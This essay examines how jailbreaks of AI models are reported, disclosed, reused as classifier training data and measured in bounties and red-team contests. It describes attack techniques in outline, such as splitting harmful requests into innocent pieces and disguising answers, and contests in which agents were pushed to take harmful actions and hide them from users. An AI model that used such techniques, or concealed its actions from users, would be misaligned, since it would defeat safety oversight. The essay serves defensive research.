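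A limited embargo would deal with most of that risk. The developers' agreements go further because they have no published end date. Some caution still makes sense after a fix, since attackers might find a variant, the technique might work on another company's model, and the answers might still be dangerous. But a developer could deal with these risks without forbidding every mention of the finding, by withholding the full prompt and the answers and letting the tester warn the other company.

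Permanent secrecy also makes developers' claims hard to check. A company can announce that outsiders spent hundreds of hours attacking its model, while those testers can't say what they found. Barton-Cooper and Gleave conclude that the agreements protect companies' reputations more than they protect the public. They base this on the wording of the agreements, not on cases of developers refusing permission to publish. Developers could answer the criticism fairly easily by reporting how often testers ask for permission and how often they get it.

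Anthropic has partly addressed the concern that governments aren't told about flaws. When Fable 5 returned, the company promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" about significant jailbreaks and to share the new safeguards so that officials could test them. This is an improvement for the US government, but Anthropic decides which jailbreaks are significant and hasn't committed to a deadline. The promise appears in a section on working with the US government, so other governments may not be told, even though their citizens use the same models.

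The agreements also put some people off reporting at all. One Hacker News user refused to sign one for the GPT-5.5 bounty, and others in the discussion objected that testers who did sign would have no recourse if OpenAI rejected a finding. Anthropic has written that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher might sell a jailbreak on the black market. The same reasoning applies when a channel exists but capable people refuse to use it.

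### Posting jailbreaks in public

Many jailbreakers skip private reporting and post their findings on X. They get immediate credit, and the developer has to respond quickly. But others may misuse the finding, and the claim spreads before anyone has checked it.

In June 2026, soon after the release of Fable 5, a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny claimed to have bypassed its safeguards. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) stated the claim as fact in its headline. One reader commented that this was unsurprising because Pliny had broken into or extracted hidden instructions from nearly every model, but that the vast majority of users couldn't do the same.

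Anthropic denied that this was a true jailbreak. According to OffSeq's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company said Pliny's method got past the model's refusals in conversation but not the separate classifiers that block help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Anthropic also said Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers Pliny shared, and that those it had written contained only general information that was already public.

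Part of the disagreement is over the definition of "jailbreak". If a jailbreak is any prompt that gets past a safeguard, and refusal training counts as a safeguard, then a method that defeats the refusals is a jailbreak even if the classifiers still block everything dangerous. Anthropic was using a stricter definition, under which the attack must also get past the classifiers. Under that definition, a post that accurately reports defeating the refusals can still mislead readers about the danger.

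The facts are harder to settle. VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* concludes that the strongest confirmed facts are that Pliny made the claim, Anthropic denied it, and the government later acted on a narrow jailbreak concern. The argument that the answers came from another model is plausible, because Anthropic's system can pass a blocked request to an older model without the user necessarily noticing. But Anthropic was judging an attack on its own product. If Pliny had first sent the evidence to a trusted third party, that party could have rerun the prompts and reported which model answered.

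Poor treatment can also push researchers to publish their findings. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite an independent researcher who publicly disclosed six Microsoft vulnerabilities as a warning of what happens when companies make legal threats or break commitments to people who report in good faith.

### A standard report that reaches several companies

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and many of the same colleagues, had proposed a standard flaw report and a centre to coordinate disclosure. The report would save testers from rewriting the same finding for every company. The centre would take over telling everyone affected, much as CERT/CC does for software.

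FLARE-AI, which Longpre and colleagues presented in 2026, is a working version of the report that also does part of the centre's job. It is an open-source web form that begins with three yes-or-no questions about whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether somebody with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the reporter answers "yes" to the last question, the normal process ends. The reporter can't upload evidence and instead gets guidance on which authorities to contact.

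The other two answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but reporters can fill in up to 30 to give more detail. Existing forms range from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on one run by MITRE, an American research organisation. When the reporter names the affected product, FLARE-AI shows the relevant company policies and suggests where to send the report.

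The reporter can then download the finished report and handle it themselves, without giving a name or leaving a copy on FLARE-AI's server. Or they can choose recipients from dozens of developers, security agencies, coordinators and public databases, and FLARE-AI sends the report to each one they choose. The report is machine-readable, so recipients can sort it automatically.

For the jailbreak in the example, the tester would name the three models and FLARE-AI would add their developers to the list of recipients. It also adds incident databases. Of the 12 existing channels Longpre and colleagues studied, 9 allow public disclosure, so a tester who accepted every suggestion might publish an attack that still worked. It would be safer to keep serious, unfixed jailbreaks out of public databases by default.

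There isn't much evidence yet about how well FLARE-AI works. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, between June and August 2025. Some of the security researchers among them used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. They complained that the form had ambiguous terms and questions without an "unknown" option, and the designers fixed both. These sessions can't show whether the form leads to more reports or faster repairs, which Longpre and colleagues leave to future research.

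Some organisations have promised to receive FLARE-AI's reports, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that the version released in July 2026 sends them directly into CERT/CC's process. That could provide the embargo and follow-up that a form can't. But companies' cooperation is still voluntary, and FLARE-AI can't release a tester from an NDA. Someone who has submitted a jailbreak to OpenAI's bounty would need OpenAI's permission to enter it in the form.

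### Narrower agreements and a clearinghouse

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to narrow their NDAs with testers. The NDAs would still cover full prompts and harmful answers, but testers could describe their work in general terms once the developer had fixed the flaw or a set period had passed. They could also tell governments and other affected developers about the flaw without asking permission. Each developer could make these changes without waiting for its rivals or for a new institution.

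In the example, the tester would report to OpenAI on the Monday and could warn Anthropic and SpaceXAI the same day. Some months later, the tester could write that one technique had worked on three companies' models and say how long each had taken to respond. Customers and officials would learn a good deal from that, while attackers would learn little.

The clearinghouse proposed for the medium term would follow the model of CERT/CC. After grading a report, it would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help the developers share fixes. When the embargo ended, the clearinghouse would help the tester publish with credit and would release statistics on how many jailbreaks had been found in each model, how serious they were and how long the repairs took.

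Disclosure is difficult when a developer does nothing. In software, the researcher can publish the flaw at the deadline, and this threat makes companies act. But publishing a jailbreak for biological weapons could help a terrorist. The clearinghouse could instead announce at the deadline that a named developer had failed to fix a serious jailbreak, and keep the technique secret. The announcement would still show attackers where to look, so the clearinghouse might have to warn the developer's government first and delay the announcement for the most dangerous findings.

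A clearinghouse would also hold a collection of jailbreaks that still work, which would make it an attractive target for hackers. Longpre and colleagues raise the same concern about any central store of flaws, and say that FLARE-AI reduces the risk by not storing reports centrally. But a clearinghouse that grades findings and coordinates repairs must store them, at least until the embargo ends.

### Reporting to the government

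CNAS proposes giving the job to the US government. CAISI, which tested Fable's safeguards, and the National Security Agency (NSA) would run a permanent process for handling new jailbreaks. Officials would reproduce each attack and its variants, test it against models from across the industry and judge how serious it was. They would then share the information within the government and authorise public disclosure in a way that limited risk. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders had the advantage.

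An outside tester who finds a jailbreak on one model may not have permission to try it on others, but the government could arrange access with each developer. If it did, officials would also have a tested report before deciding whether to restrict a model.

The disadvantage is that the government would control what the public learned. An intelligence agency might want some jailbreaks left unfixed so it could use them, and a tester in another country might not want to report to the NSA. Developers might also hesitate to pass on a finding if they thought officials would take their model offline. CNAS hopes to reduce that fear by matching the response to the severity of the finding, from a simple repair to the loss of public access. Foreign testers could more easily trust a private clearinghouse that notified the government and the developers together, but it would lack the authority to make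 anyone respond.

### What developers and the government already share

The Frontier Model Forum has brokered an information-sharing agreement among its member companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe it as a way for members to exchange jailbreak data and good practice on safeguards. They urge the members to use it heavily and to publish how much they do, which suggests that outsiders can't currently tell how much it is used.

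The other arrangement comes from the US executive order of 2 June 2026 on advanced AI. Section 2(d) sets up what Anthropic calls an "interagency cybersecurity vulnerability clearinghouse", which the company has promised to join. Despite the similar name, it seems quite different from the clearinghouse Barton-Cooper and Gleave want. Anthropic's description suggests it handles weaknesses in software, and the company lists its promise to notify officials about jailbreaks separately. A jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon probably wouldn't lead to a report there, though one that produced a new software exploit might.

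In the example, OpenAI could use the Forum's agreement to warn Anthropic about the tester's jailbreak without waiting for anyone's permission. SpaceXAI isn't among the members that Barton-Cooper and Gleave name. Unless it has joined, or OpenAI contacts it directly, its model could keep answering the tester's questions long after OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had stopped.

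## Whether findings can be reused as training data

A jailbreak report contains a prompt that worked and often the answer it produced, so it is a natural training example for a safety classifier. The terms the tester accepted determine whether a developer may use it that way. Even when the terms allow reuse, a developer can learn little from a finding. Reuse may also be unfair to the tester, even if it is lawful and makes the model safer.

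### What testers sign away

The terms of Anthropic's biology bounty contain one of the clearest clauses on reuse. All data that testers submit "may be used, stored, shared, and/or published by Anthropic indefinitely" for purposes that include safety research and model development. The clause covers data submitted to the company's products in connection with the programme, so it seems to include failed prompts as well as formal reports. Anthropic could therefore keep and use the attempts of testers who find no universal jailbreak, even though those testers may be paid nothing.

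HackerOne, which hosts the bounty, introduced new terms in May (HackerOne, 2026). Under them, HackerOne doesn't claim ownership of anything a tester submits, but the tester gives HackerOne a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use it for business purposes, including product development. The tester also gives the customer, here Anthropic, a licence connected with the customer's use of HackerOne's services. That licence is narrower than Anthropic's own clause, but anyone who submits a report also accepts Anthropic's programme policy.

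Bugcrowd's *Standard Disclosure Terms* are more demanding and require testers to assign Bugcrowd all their rights in the information they find about vulnerabilities. Where the law doesn't allow this, Bugcrowd gets an exclusive, perpetual licence instead. The assignment applies even if the tester isn't paid, for example because somebody else reported the flaw first. A customer can replace these rules in its own programme brief. Bugcrowd hosts OpenAI's public bounties, so its terms apply there unless OpenAI has changed them.

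The disclosure rule for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 biology contest limits what testers can reveal, but it doesn't settle who owns the material or whether OpenAI may train on it.

Under the rules in force in June 2025, contestants in Gray Swan's Arena gave the company "and its partners" an irrevocable, worldwide licence to use and share their entries "for any purpose". The rules didn't define "partners", which could include the AI developers that sponsor the contests. Under Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* (2024) for its other services, users own their prompts and the answers, but the company may use both to improve its services unless it agrees otherwise.

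| Programme or platform | Who owns a submission | Who may train on it | Who may publish it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's biology bounty | Terms don't transfer ownership | Anthropic | Anthropic, or the tester with its consent |
| OpenAI's biology bounty | Disclosure rule doesn't settle this | Disclosure rule doesn't settle this | The tester needs OpenAI's consent |
| HackerOne's standard terms | HackerOne claims no ownership | Licence seems broad enough for HackerOne, but it has promised not to use confidential data | HackerOne and the customer may distribute copies, and the customer's policy binds the tester |
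| Bugcrowd's standard terms | Bugcrowd | Terms seem broad enough for Bugcrowd and its customers, but Bugcrowd has said it doesn't | Bugcrowd and the programme's sponsor, or the tester with the customer's consent |
| Gray Swan's Arena, June 2025 | Terms don't transfer ownership | Gray Swan and its partners | Gray Swan and its partners, and normally contestants once it has awarded all the prizes |

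Ownership matters less than it might appear from the table, because copyright in a prompt would protect its wording but not the technique behind it. Testers who keep the copyright but sign an NDA can do very little with a jailbreak, while Arena contestants who have licensed everything to Gray Swan can usually publish their jailbreaks after the contest.

### The platforms' promises not to train

Bug hunters have also worried that the platforms themselves would use their reports to train AI systems that could replace them. According to SC Media, researchers raised the concern after HackerOne launched a security testing service that combines autonomous agents with human experts. HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, replied that the company doesn't train generative AI on researchers' submissions or customers' confidential data, and doesn't let third parties do so. Bugcrowd and a rival platform,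 Intigriti, gave similar assurances.

*Responsible AI at HackerOne* (Singh and Prins, 2026) repeats the promise on the company's behalf. HackerOne's AI agents check reports for duplicates, judge whether they are in scope and try to build working demonstrations of the bugs. But HackerOne says its AI suppliers, which include Anthropic, don't keep the data or train on it.

HackerOne's promise covers only "confidential" data, so a report that the customer has published may fall outside it. HackerOne could also withdraw the promise more easily than testers could withdraw their licence, which is irrevocable. The promise applies to the models of HackerOne and its suppliers, and doesn't restrict what customers do with the reports they receive. Anthropic, for example, can train on a report that a tester submits to Anthropic's own bounty, though not on one that it processes as HackerOne's supplier.

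### How a report becomes training data

A developer that wants to train a classifier on a reported jailbreak would normally take five steps:

1. Collect at least one example of the attack succeeding.
2. Have a language model write many variants that use the same technique to ask for different harmful things.
3. Add harmless requests, including some that look like the attack.
4. Retrain the classifier on the mixture.
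5. Test it on attacks and harmless requests that weren't in the training data.

The variants are meant to keep the classifier from learning only the wording of one prompt. The harmless requests keep it from treating, for example, every question about viruses as an attack. Ordinary questions are easy to collect but also easy to tell apart from attacks, so harmless requests that resemble attacks are better for teaching the classifier where the boundary lies.

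*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested most of this procedure. It argued that because nobody had made a model immune to jailbreaks, developers should also get better at blocking new ones quickly. Anthropic partly funded the study.

The researchers used six known attack strategies against OpenAI's GPT-4o and two small models that anyone can download. A separate classifier screened each model's incoming prompts. The researchers gave their defences one or a few successful examples of each strategy, and another language model then tried to write 1,000 variants per strategy. The harmless requests came from WildChat, a public collection of questions that people had asked ChatGPT.

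The researchers compared five defences. Retraining the classifier worked best: after one example of each attack strategy, it cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by 99.6% on average. The researchers also altered each strategy to imitate attackers who adapt, for instance by changing the code that disguised a request. The success rate of these unseen versions fell by 93.6%. For an attack that had worked 500 times in 1,000, these reductions would leave about 2 successes for the familiar version and 32 for the altered one.

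Another defence used text patterns written by a language model to filter out the attacks. It did nearly as well on familiar attacks but much worse on altered ones, since a filter that recognises an attack by its wording is easy to evade by rewording the attack.

When the researchers retrained the classifier only on repeated copies of the original examples, attacks still succeeded about 12% of the time, averaged over familiar and altered versions. With the full set of variants, they succeeded about 1.3% of the time. Using a more capable model to write the variants also helped, though less consistently.

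The retrained classifier refused harmless requests only slightly more often than before. But the researchers caution that it may have partly learned what WildChat questions look like, so users with unusual but innocent requests might have had a worse experience.

Peng and colleagues also explain when rapid response isn't enough. Someone has to find the jailbreak before it does much damage, which is one reason they recommend bug bounties. Rapid response works best when an attacker needs a long series of answers, since the developer may be able to intervene partway through. Blocking later answers is too late if a single one could cause great harm. Attackers who know how a developer generates its variants might also design attacks that those variants miss.

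The models in the study are now old, and all six strategies were already public. The results are good evidence that one report can help block many related attacks, but they don't show how well the same method would protect a current model against an entirely new attack.

### What retraining on the Amazon report achieved

The clearest recent case is the classifier Anthropic trained after Amazon's report on Fable 5. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flags harmless coding requests more often. The company also says the few attempts that get through may produce information too vague to help an attacker.

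Anthropic gave no figure for the additional false positives or for how much the retraining helped against other techniques. The 99% is therefore comparable to the 2024 study's result for familiar attacks, not its result for altered ones.

Because most requests are harmless, even a small rise in a classifier's false positive rate can add more false positives than the number of attacks it stops. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 out of every million coding requests use the reported technique. A classifier that blocks 99% of them stops 99 attacks. If it also flags an extra 0.1% of harmless requests, it interrupts about 1,000, or roughly ten for every attack it stops. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to an older model, so those users get a less capable assistant rather than a refusal. That makes each mistake less disruptive, but programmers who pay for the newest model may still resent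 the switch.

By Anthropic's account, the benefit in this case was also small. The company places the technique in what it calls a safety margin, requests that are probably harmless but that its classifiers block as a precaution. If a developer retrained its classifiers after every minor report, the margin could grow until the product became much less useful. An Anthropic spokesperson gave Fortune (2026) a similar warning about a different Fable 5 safeguard, which limits help with developing frontier AI models. The spokesperson said users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers "to respond to new threats".

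### Training from written rules

Developers can also create much of their training data without waiting for anyone to attack the model. Anthropic described one method in February 2025, when it introduced its Constitutional Classifiers. Staff write a "constitution", a list of principles defining which content is allowed. Recipes for mustard are allowed, for example, but not recipes for mustard gas. Claude uses the list to write many example prompts and answers, both allowed and forbidden. Anthropic then translates some into other languages and rewrites some in the style of known jailbreaks. It trains the classifiers on the results, along with harmless queries from a contractor.

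This method needs far fewer human attacks, and a developer can extend it to a new subject by adding a rule. In Anthropic's automated test of 10,000 jailbreak prompts, 86% succeeded against a Claude model without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. But the test prompts were also synthetic, and many used attacks that people had already discovered. People who later attacked the system by hand got past it with methods that the synthetic training data hadn't prepared it for.

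Rewriting the written rules can also make a classifier less strict. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology questions blocked, including harmless ones about symptoms and laboratory results. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote the constitution to allow more of them, consulted internal and external experts, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, Fable 5 handed about 85% fewer biology requests to a weaker model. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests and research that could be used for good or harm. But it didn't publish the share of harmful requests that the classifier misses, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made the model easier to misuse.

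Some weaknesses need more than new training data. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that further adversarial testing exposed two kinds of attack that the original system handled badly. One broke a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, and the other disguised the answer. Part of the problem was that one classifier processed the question and another processed the answer. More training examples might have helped, but neither classifier could have evaluated the two together.

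Anthropic replaced the pair with a single classifier that reads both sides. In tests by human attackers, this cut successful attempts by more than half, but it increased computation by 50%. To reduce the computation, Anthropic added a lightweight first check that uses signals from inside the model and sends only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier. The final system adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model. It refused 0.05% of harmless queries during a month of real use.

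The most valuable part of an outside tester's report may therefore be the idea behind the attack. A developer can have a model write a thousand variants, but somebody first has to notice that splitting up a request works. Outside testers may lose some of this advantage, since Anthropic suggests that automated red-teaming, in which AI systems look for attacks, could help produce better training data.

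### Why some attacks must stay out of training

A developer that trains its classifier on every attack it knows about has none left to test how well the classifier handles new ones. A good result on the training attacks might only mean that the classifier had learned to recognise them. Developers therefore need a held-out set of attacks that they use only for testing.

Suppose outside testers have reported 100 families of attack, where a family is a group of prompts that use the same basic trick. The developer trains a classifier on 80 families, holds out the other 20, and then tests the classifier on new variants from both groups. The results below are invented, and the last column assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently.

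| Families | Number | Variants blocked | Chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | 80 | 99% | 5% |
| Held out | 20 | 60% | 92% |

Only the 60% figure estimates how the classifier would perform against a new kind of attack. If the developer combined the groups and weighted every family equally, it could report that the classifier blocked 91% of attacks. That result would be accurate for this collection but very misleading about an attacker with a new idea, who would probably get through within five attempts.

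The developer has to divide the collection into training and test data by family rather than by prompt. If it put half of each family's variants in training and half in the test, every test prompt would have close relatives in the training data, and the result would be close to 99%. The altered attacks in the 2024 study fall between the two groups in the table, because the classifier had seen the strategies they came from but not those versions.

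A held-out set of 20 attack families gives only a rough estimate of how many the classifier can block. If it blocked 12 families completely and missed the other 8, the uncertainty range for its block rate would be about 40% to 80%. Holding out 50 families would narrow the range to 46% to 74% at the same block rate, but would leave fewer attacks for training.

A developer can hold attacks out of training for testing without leaving customers exposed to techniques it knows about. It can train a test version on 80 of 100 attack families, measure it on the other 20, and then train the released version on all 100. The released version will probably be at least as good against new attacks as the test version was.

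But the developer can't use those 20 families to test the released version or, most likely, its successors. It needs new attacks, ideally ones that testers reported after training ended, and it can best measure the classifier by testing it on them before using them for training. Outside testers therefore remain useful even if synthetic data makes their old reports less useful for training.

Even a good held-out set contains only attacks that somebody chose to report. If malicious people use techniques that outside testers rarely think of, the classifier may do worse than the 60% against them.

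### Whether testers get a fair return

Some people objected that Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 was a way to get free labour. TechRadar's *Anthropic has a new security system* quotes a Twitter user who accused the company of "having the community do your work for you with no reward" to increase its profits on closed models.

The complaint about "no reward" became less accurate once Anthropic added cash prizes, but most participants still earned nothing, while Anthropic gained data from all of them. Anthropic had said the challenge would let it gather more data and improve its method, and it promised to use the findings in future versions. Participants had over 300,000 exchanges with the model, so the $55,000 in prizes comes to about 18 cents per exchange.

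That isn't the market price of the data, since many of the exchanges were probably repetitive or useless for training. But Anthropic got harmless queries for the same classifiers from a contractor, who was presumably paid whether or not each query was useful. It would be odd if the people who wrote those queries had a better claim to payment than the people who supplied skilled attacks.

Gray Swan's business raises the same issue more directly. Its *Test Safety at Scale* offers AI developers access to "thousands of incentivized red teamers" who find weaknesses that internal teams miss. The 2025 Arena rules required contestants to write their attacks without automated tools, so the company was collecting human work that a developer couldn't easily generate itself, including work from contestants who won no prize.

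Testers agreed to the terms, which is a good answer to the charge that developers take data without permission, at least where the terms are as clear as Anthropic's. It is a weaker answer to the charge of unfairness, because testers usually can't negotiate, and under most of these terms they can't withdraw their permission later. A tester who wants to be paid for reporting a dangerous biological jailbreak also has few other options. But many testers want their findings to make the model safer, and might be disappointed if the developer didn't train on them.

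Paying a royalty each time a finding improved a model would be impractical. Once a developer has turned one prompt into 1,000 variants and mixed them with synthetic data, nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from the original. In the 2024 study, a single example was enough to block most related attacks, so the first report in a family is probably worth much more than the twentieth. A developer could instead pay generously for a new family and less for a variation. It could also state in its announcement, as well as in its terms, that it will train on failed attempts.

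Crediting testers would also help, and it requires very little. Anthropic named the winners of its 2025 challenge, but under the terms of its biology bounty it forbids testers from discussing their jailbreaks without permission. A developer that has already trained on a technique has less reason to hide who discovered it, as long as the developer keeps the prompt and the answers private.

### Publishing attacks, or sharing them among developers

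If volunteers supply the data, there is a case for letting everyone use it. Small developers that can't afford a bounty could train their own classifiers on published attacks. Academics could check companies' claims, and testers could show others what they had done.

Researchers already depend on public collections. Peng and colleagues took harmful requests from AdvBench, attack software from EasyJailbreak and ordinary questions from WildChat, all published by other researchers. They then released their own attacks, defences and test programs so that others could repeat the experiment or improve on it.

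But their attacks used strategies that were already known. A collection of recent findings from a biology bounty would be far more dangerous, because some of the techniques might still work on other companies' models.

Publishing a collection of attacks also makes it less useful for testing, because developers may then train on it, either deliberately or because it is in data they gathered from the internet. A high score on a well-known public set may then be like the 99% in the example above. Public collections are therefore more useful for research on methods than for judging how well a current product would withstand a new attack.

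Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that developers routinely exchange jailbreak data, as a middle option between secrecy and publication. They compare this to sharing crash data from self-driving cars. Members of the Frontier Model Forum can already exchange such data under its information-sharing agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also propose a clearinghouse, which could securely host shared datasets for training classifiers.

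The testers' contracts seem unlikely to prevent developers from sharing findings with each other. Anthropic's terms let it share submissions, and HackerOne's standard terms give customers a licence they can pass on. A developer could therefore send a tester's jailbreak to its rivals without asking the tester, even though the tester may need permission to do the same.

Sharing would let every developer learn from attacks on the others. If four companies each collected 25 different families of attack, each could train on all 100. But a company that ran no bounty could join and get the same 100 for free, which would leave the others with less reason to pay testers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that participating developers fund the clearinghouse's rewards, which would reduce this problem. It could also benefit testers, because the companies using a finding would all help pay for it.

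A shared dataset would also tempt hackers as much as any other central store of jailbreaks. Developers outside the group would get no protection from the data, and neither academics nor the public could use it to check the members' claims. Classifiers trained on the same attacks might miss the same kinds of attack, so someone who found a way past one might get past them all.

A clearinghouse could use the same reports to measure robustness before sharing them. When a new jailbreak arrived, its staff could run variants against each member's current model, record how many each model blocked, and then send the attack to all members for training. None of the models would have trained on that report, so the variants would work like a held-out set, and the test would delay repairs by only a few hours. The clearinghouse could later publish the block rates without the prompts.

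## What outside testers have found, and what an unclaimed prize shows

In several of Anthropic's contests, nobody found a universal jailbreak that met the company's definition. In Gray Swan's contests on AI agents, testers broke every model at least once. These results are hard to compare because the tasks, models and definitions of success differed. Most of the results also come from the organisers, or from developers reporting on their own products.

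### Anthropic's first two contests

Anthropic's first classifier bounty ran for two months and tested a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants and counted 183 of them as active, meaning they had sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers had blocked them at least three times. Testers looked for a single technique that would get the model to answer all ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. No technique got passing answers to all ten questions.

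Anthropic's headline figure for the time testers spent is more than 3,000 hours. Its best estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417. It derived these figures from usage logs and calibrated them against the hours testers reported, so they may be too high.

Some testers got fairly close. Nine of the 113 reports had answers that met the half-detail standard for more than six questions. When Anthropic required about as much detail as an unguarded model gives, no report met the standard for more than five.

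The prototype was also far too strict for ordinary use. It refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, and a classifier that blocks so much is bound to stop many attacks along with harmless requests. The result was encouraging for the method but gave little evidence that it could protect a product people would want to use.

One report did seem to answer all ten questions. Anthropic didn't count it as a universal jailbreak because it found that a software error had let testers receive up to 128 tokens (words or parts of words) after the classifier flagged an answer. Excluding it makes sense in a test of the classifier, but somebody trying to build a weapon wouldn't care which part of the system had failed.

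The public challenge of February 2025 lasted a week and had eight questions, all about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. A chart on the same page gives 339 as the number who passed the first question, so more people may have tried. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two days. Anthropic judged that one of them had a universal jailbreak. It called another borderline, partly because the tester had to feed in parts of the last answer, and decided that the other two didn't qualify.

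It isn't clear why the public succeeded where the invited testers had failed. By then Anthropic had reworked its classifiers to refuse far fewer harmless requests, which may have left more gaps. The challenge also had fewer questions and attracted different people.

Participants in the challenge had two advantages over a real attacker. They learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. In normal use, it could have investigated suspicious accounts and updated its defences.

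### Later versions of the classifiers

In January 2026, Anthropic published results for four more systems, each tested with eight questions. It called a flaw "high-risk" if a single attack got the system to answer more than five of them with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. The first system in the table was probably the target of Anthropic's May 2025 bounty (Anthropic, 2025), since both involved Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

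| System | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for questions and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | None at full detail |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail |

The last two entries use different standards. For the two-stage version, Anthropic says only that no attack got all eight answers in about as much detail as an unguarded model would give. An attack that got all eight with half that detail would have counted in the other rows.

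Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the production version, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. The one high-risk flaw took 30 hours to find. Anthropic said that no tester had yet discovered a universal jailbreak.

Anthropic's claim is correct only if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight target questions. A footnote in the January paper defines a universal jailbreak as one that consistently works on a majority of them. The high-risk flaw must have worked on six or seven, which is a majority.

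The improvement over the older systems is also less certain than it looks. Testers found 0.005 high-risk flaws per thousand attempts on the production version, compared with 0.019 on the pair of separate classifiers. But if the production version had been as weak as that pair, testers would have found about 3.7 high-risk flaws on average in 198,000 attempts, with a 12% chance of finding one or none. They would have found about 1.1 universal jailbreaks (attacks that got answers to all eight questions), with a 32% chance of finding none. The absence of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that the newer system is better.

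These calculations treat all attempts as equally good, so they probably understate the progress. Before testing the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions and gave testers the old ones and their grading rubrics for practice. It also shifted the rewards towards universal attacks. Better-prepared testers with stronger incentives should have found more flaws if these systems had been as weak as the earlier ones.

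### The contests on AI agents

Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger contest from 8 March to 6 April 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models. The models acted as agents in 44 simulated settings, and the testers tried to make them break a stated policy, for example by revealing another patient's medical records. An automated judge assessed each attack, and human experts from the institute heard appeals. More than 62,000 attacks succeeded, and testers got every model to show every behaviour they targeted.

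A successor at the end of 2025 set a harder test. In most scenarios, testers had to get the agent to carry out a harmful action and hide this from the user in its final answer. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

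Employees of some of the companies under test (Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta) co-wrote the paper. But the organisers hid the models' names and shuffled their order for each tester, which made it difficult for anyone to favour or target a particular company.

About 3% of attempts succeeded in each contest. This doesn't show that agents had stopped improving, because the models and tasks differed and the second contest had a stricter definition of success. Testers in the second contest could also read the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. Real attackers rarely know so much, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this kind.

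The organisers planned to repeat the contest every quarter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. The contest Kahn described in October tested the same kind of attack under more realistic conditions.

### What specialists found

Experts at the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak against the cyber safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied for the test. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that these requests included longer tasks carried out by agents. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but the institute couldn't verify how well the final version worked.

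Six hours is less than 1% of the 1,736 hours that testers spent on Anthropic's production classifiers. But the institute was testing a different company's model, GPT-5.5, for help with hacking rather than weapons. It's also unclear whether the six hours were elapsed time or the team's combined working time. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the attackers' skill and how much from the safeguards.

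A footnote in Anthropic's January paper allows a closer comparison. Bounty testers made 569,000 attempts on the two-stage version without finding an attack that Anthropic considered universal. Expert testers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic doesn't say how many hours the experts worked, so this isn't a controlled comparison either, but it shows that a prize can go unclaimed while the flaw it was meant to uncover remains.

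The UK AI Security Institute's wider experience suggests that safeguards are improving but can still be broken. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes two models released six months apart. For certain kinds of request, the second took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the first. Even so, the institute had found weaknesses in every system it had tested.

### What no success in *n* hours shows

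Suppose that testers find universal jailbreaks at a constant average rate of *r* per hour, and that each hour of work is independent of the others. The chance that they find none in *n* hours is then e^(−*rn*). If *r* is so high that this chance falls below 5%, the rate is hard to reconcile with an unclaimed prize. The 95% upper bound is therefore the value of *r* for which

e^(−*rn*) = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *rn* ≈ 3, so *r* is at most about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

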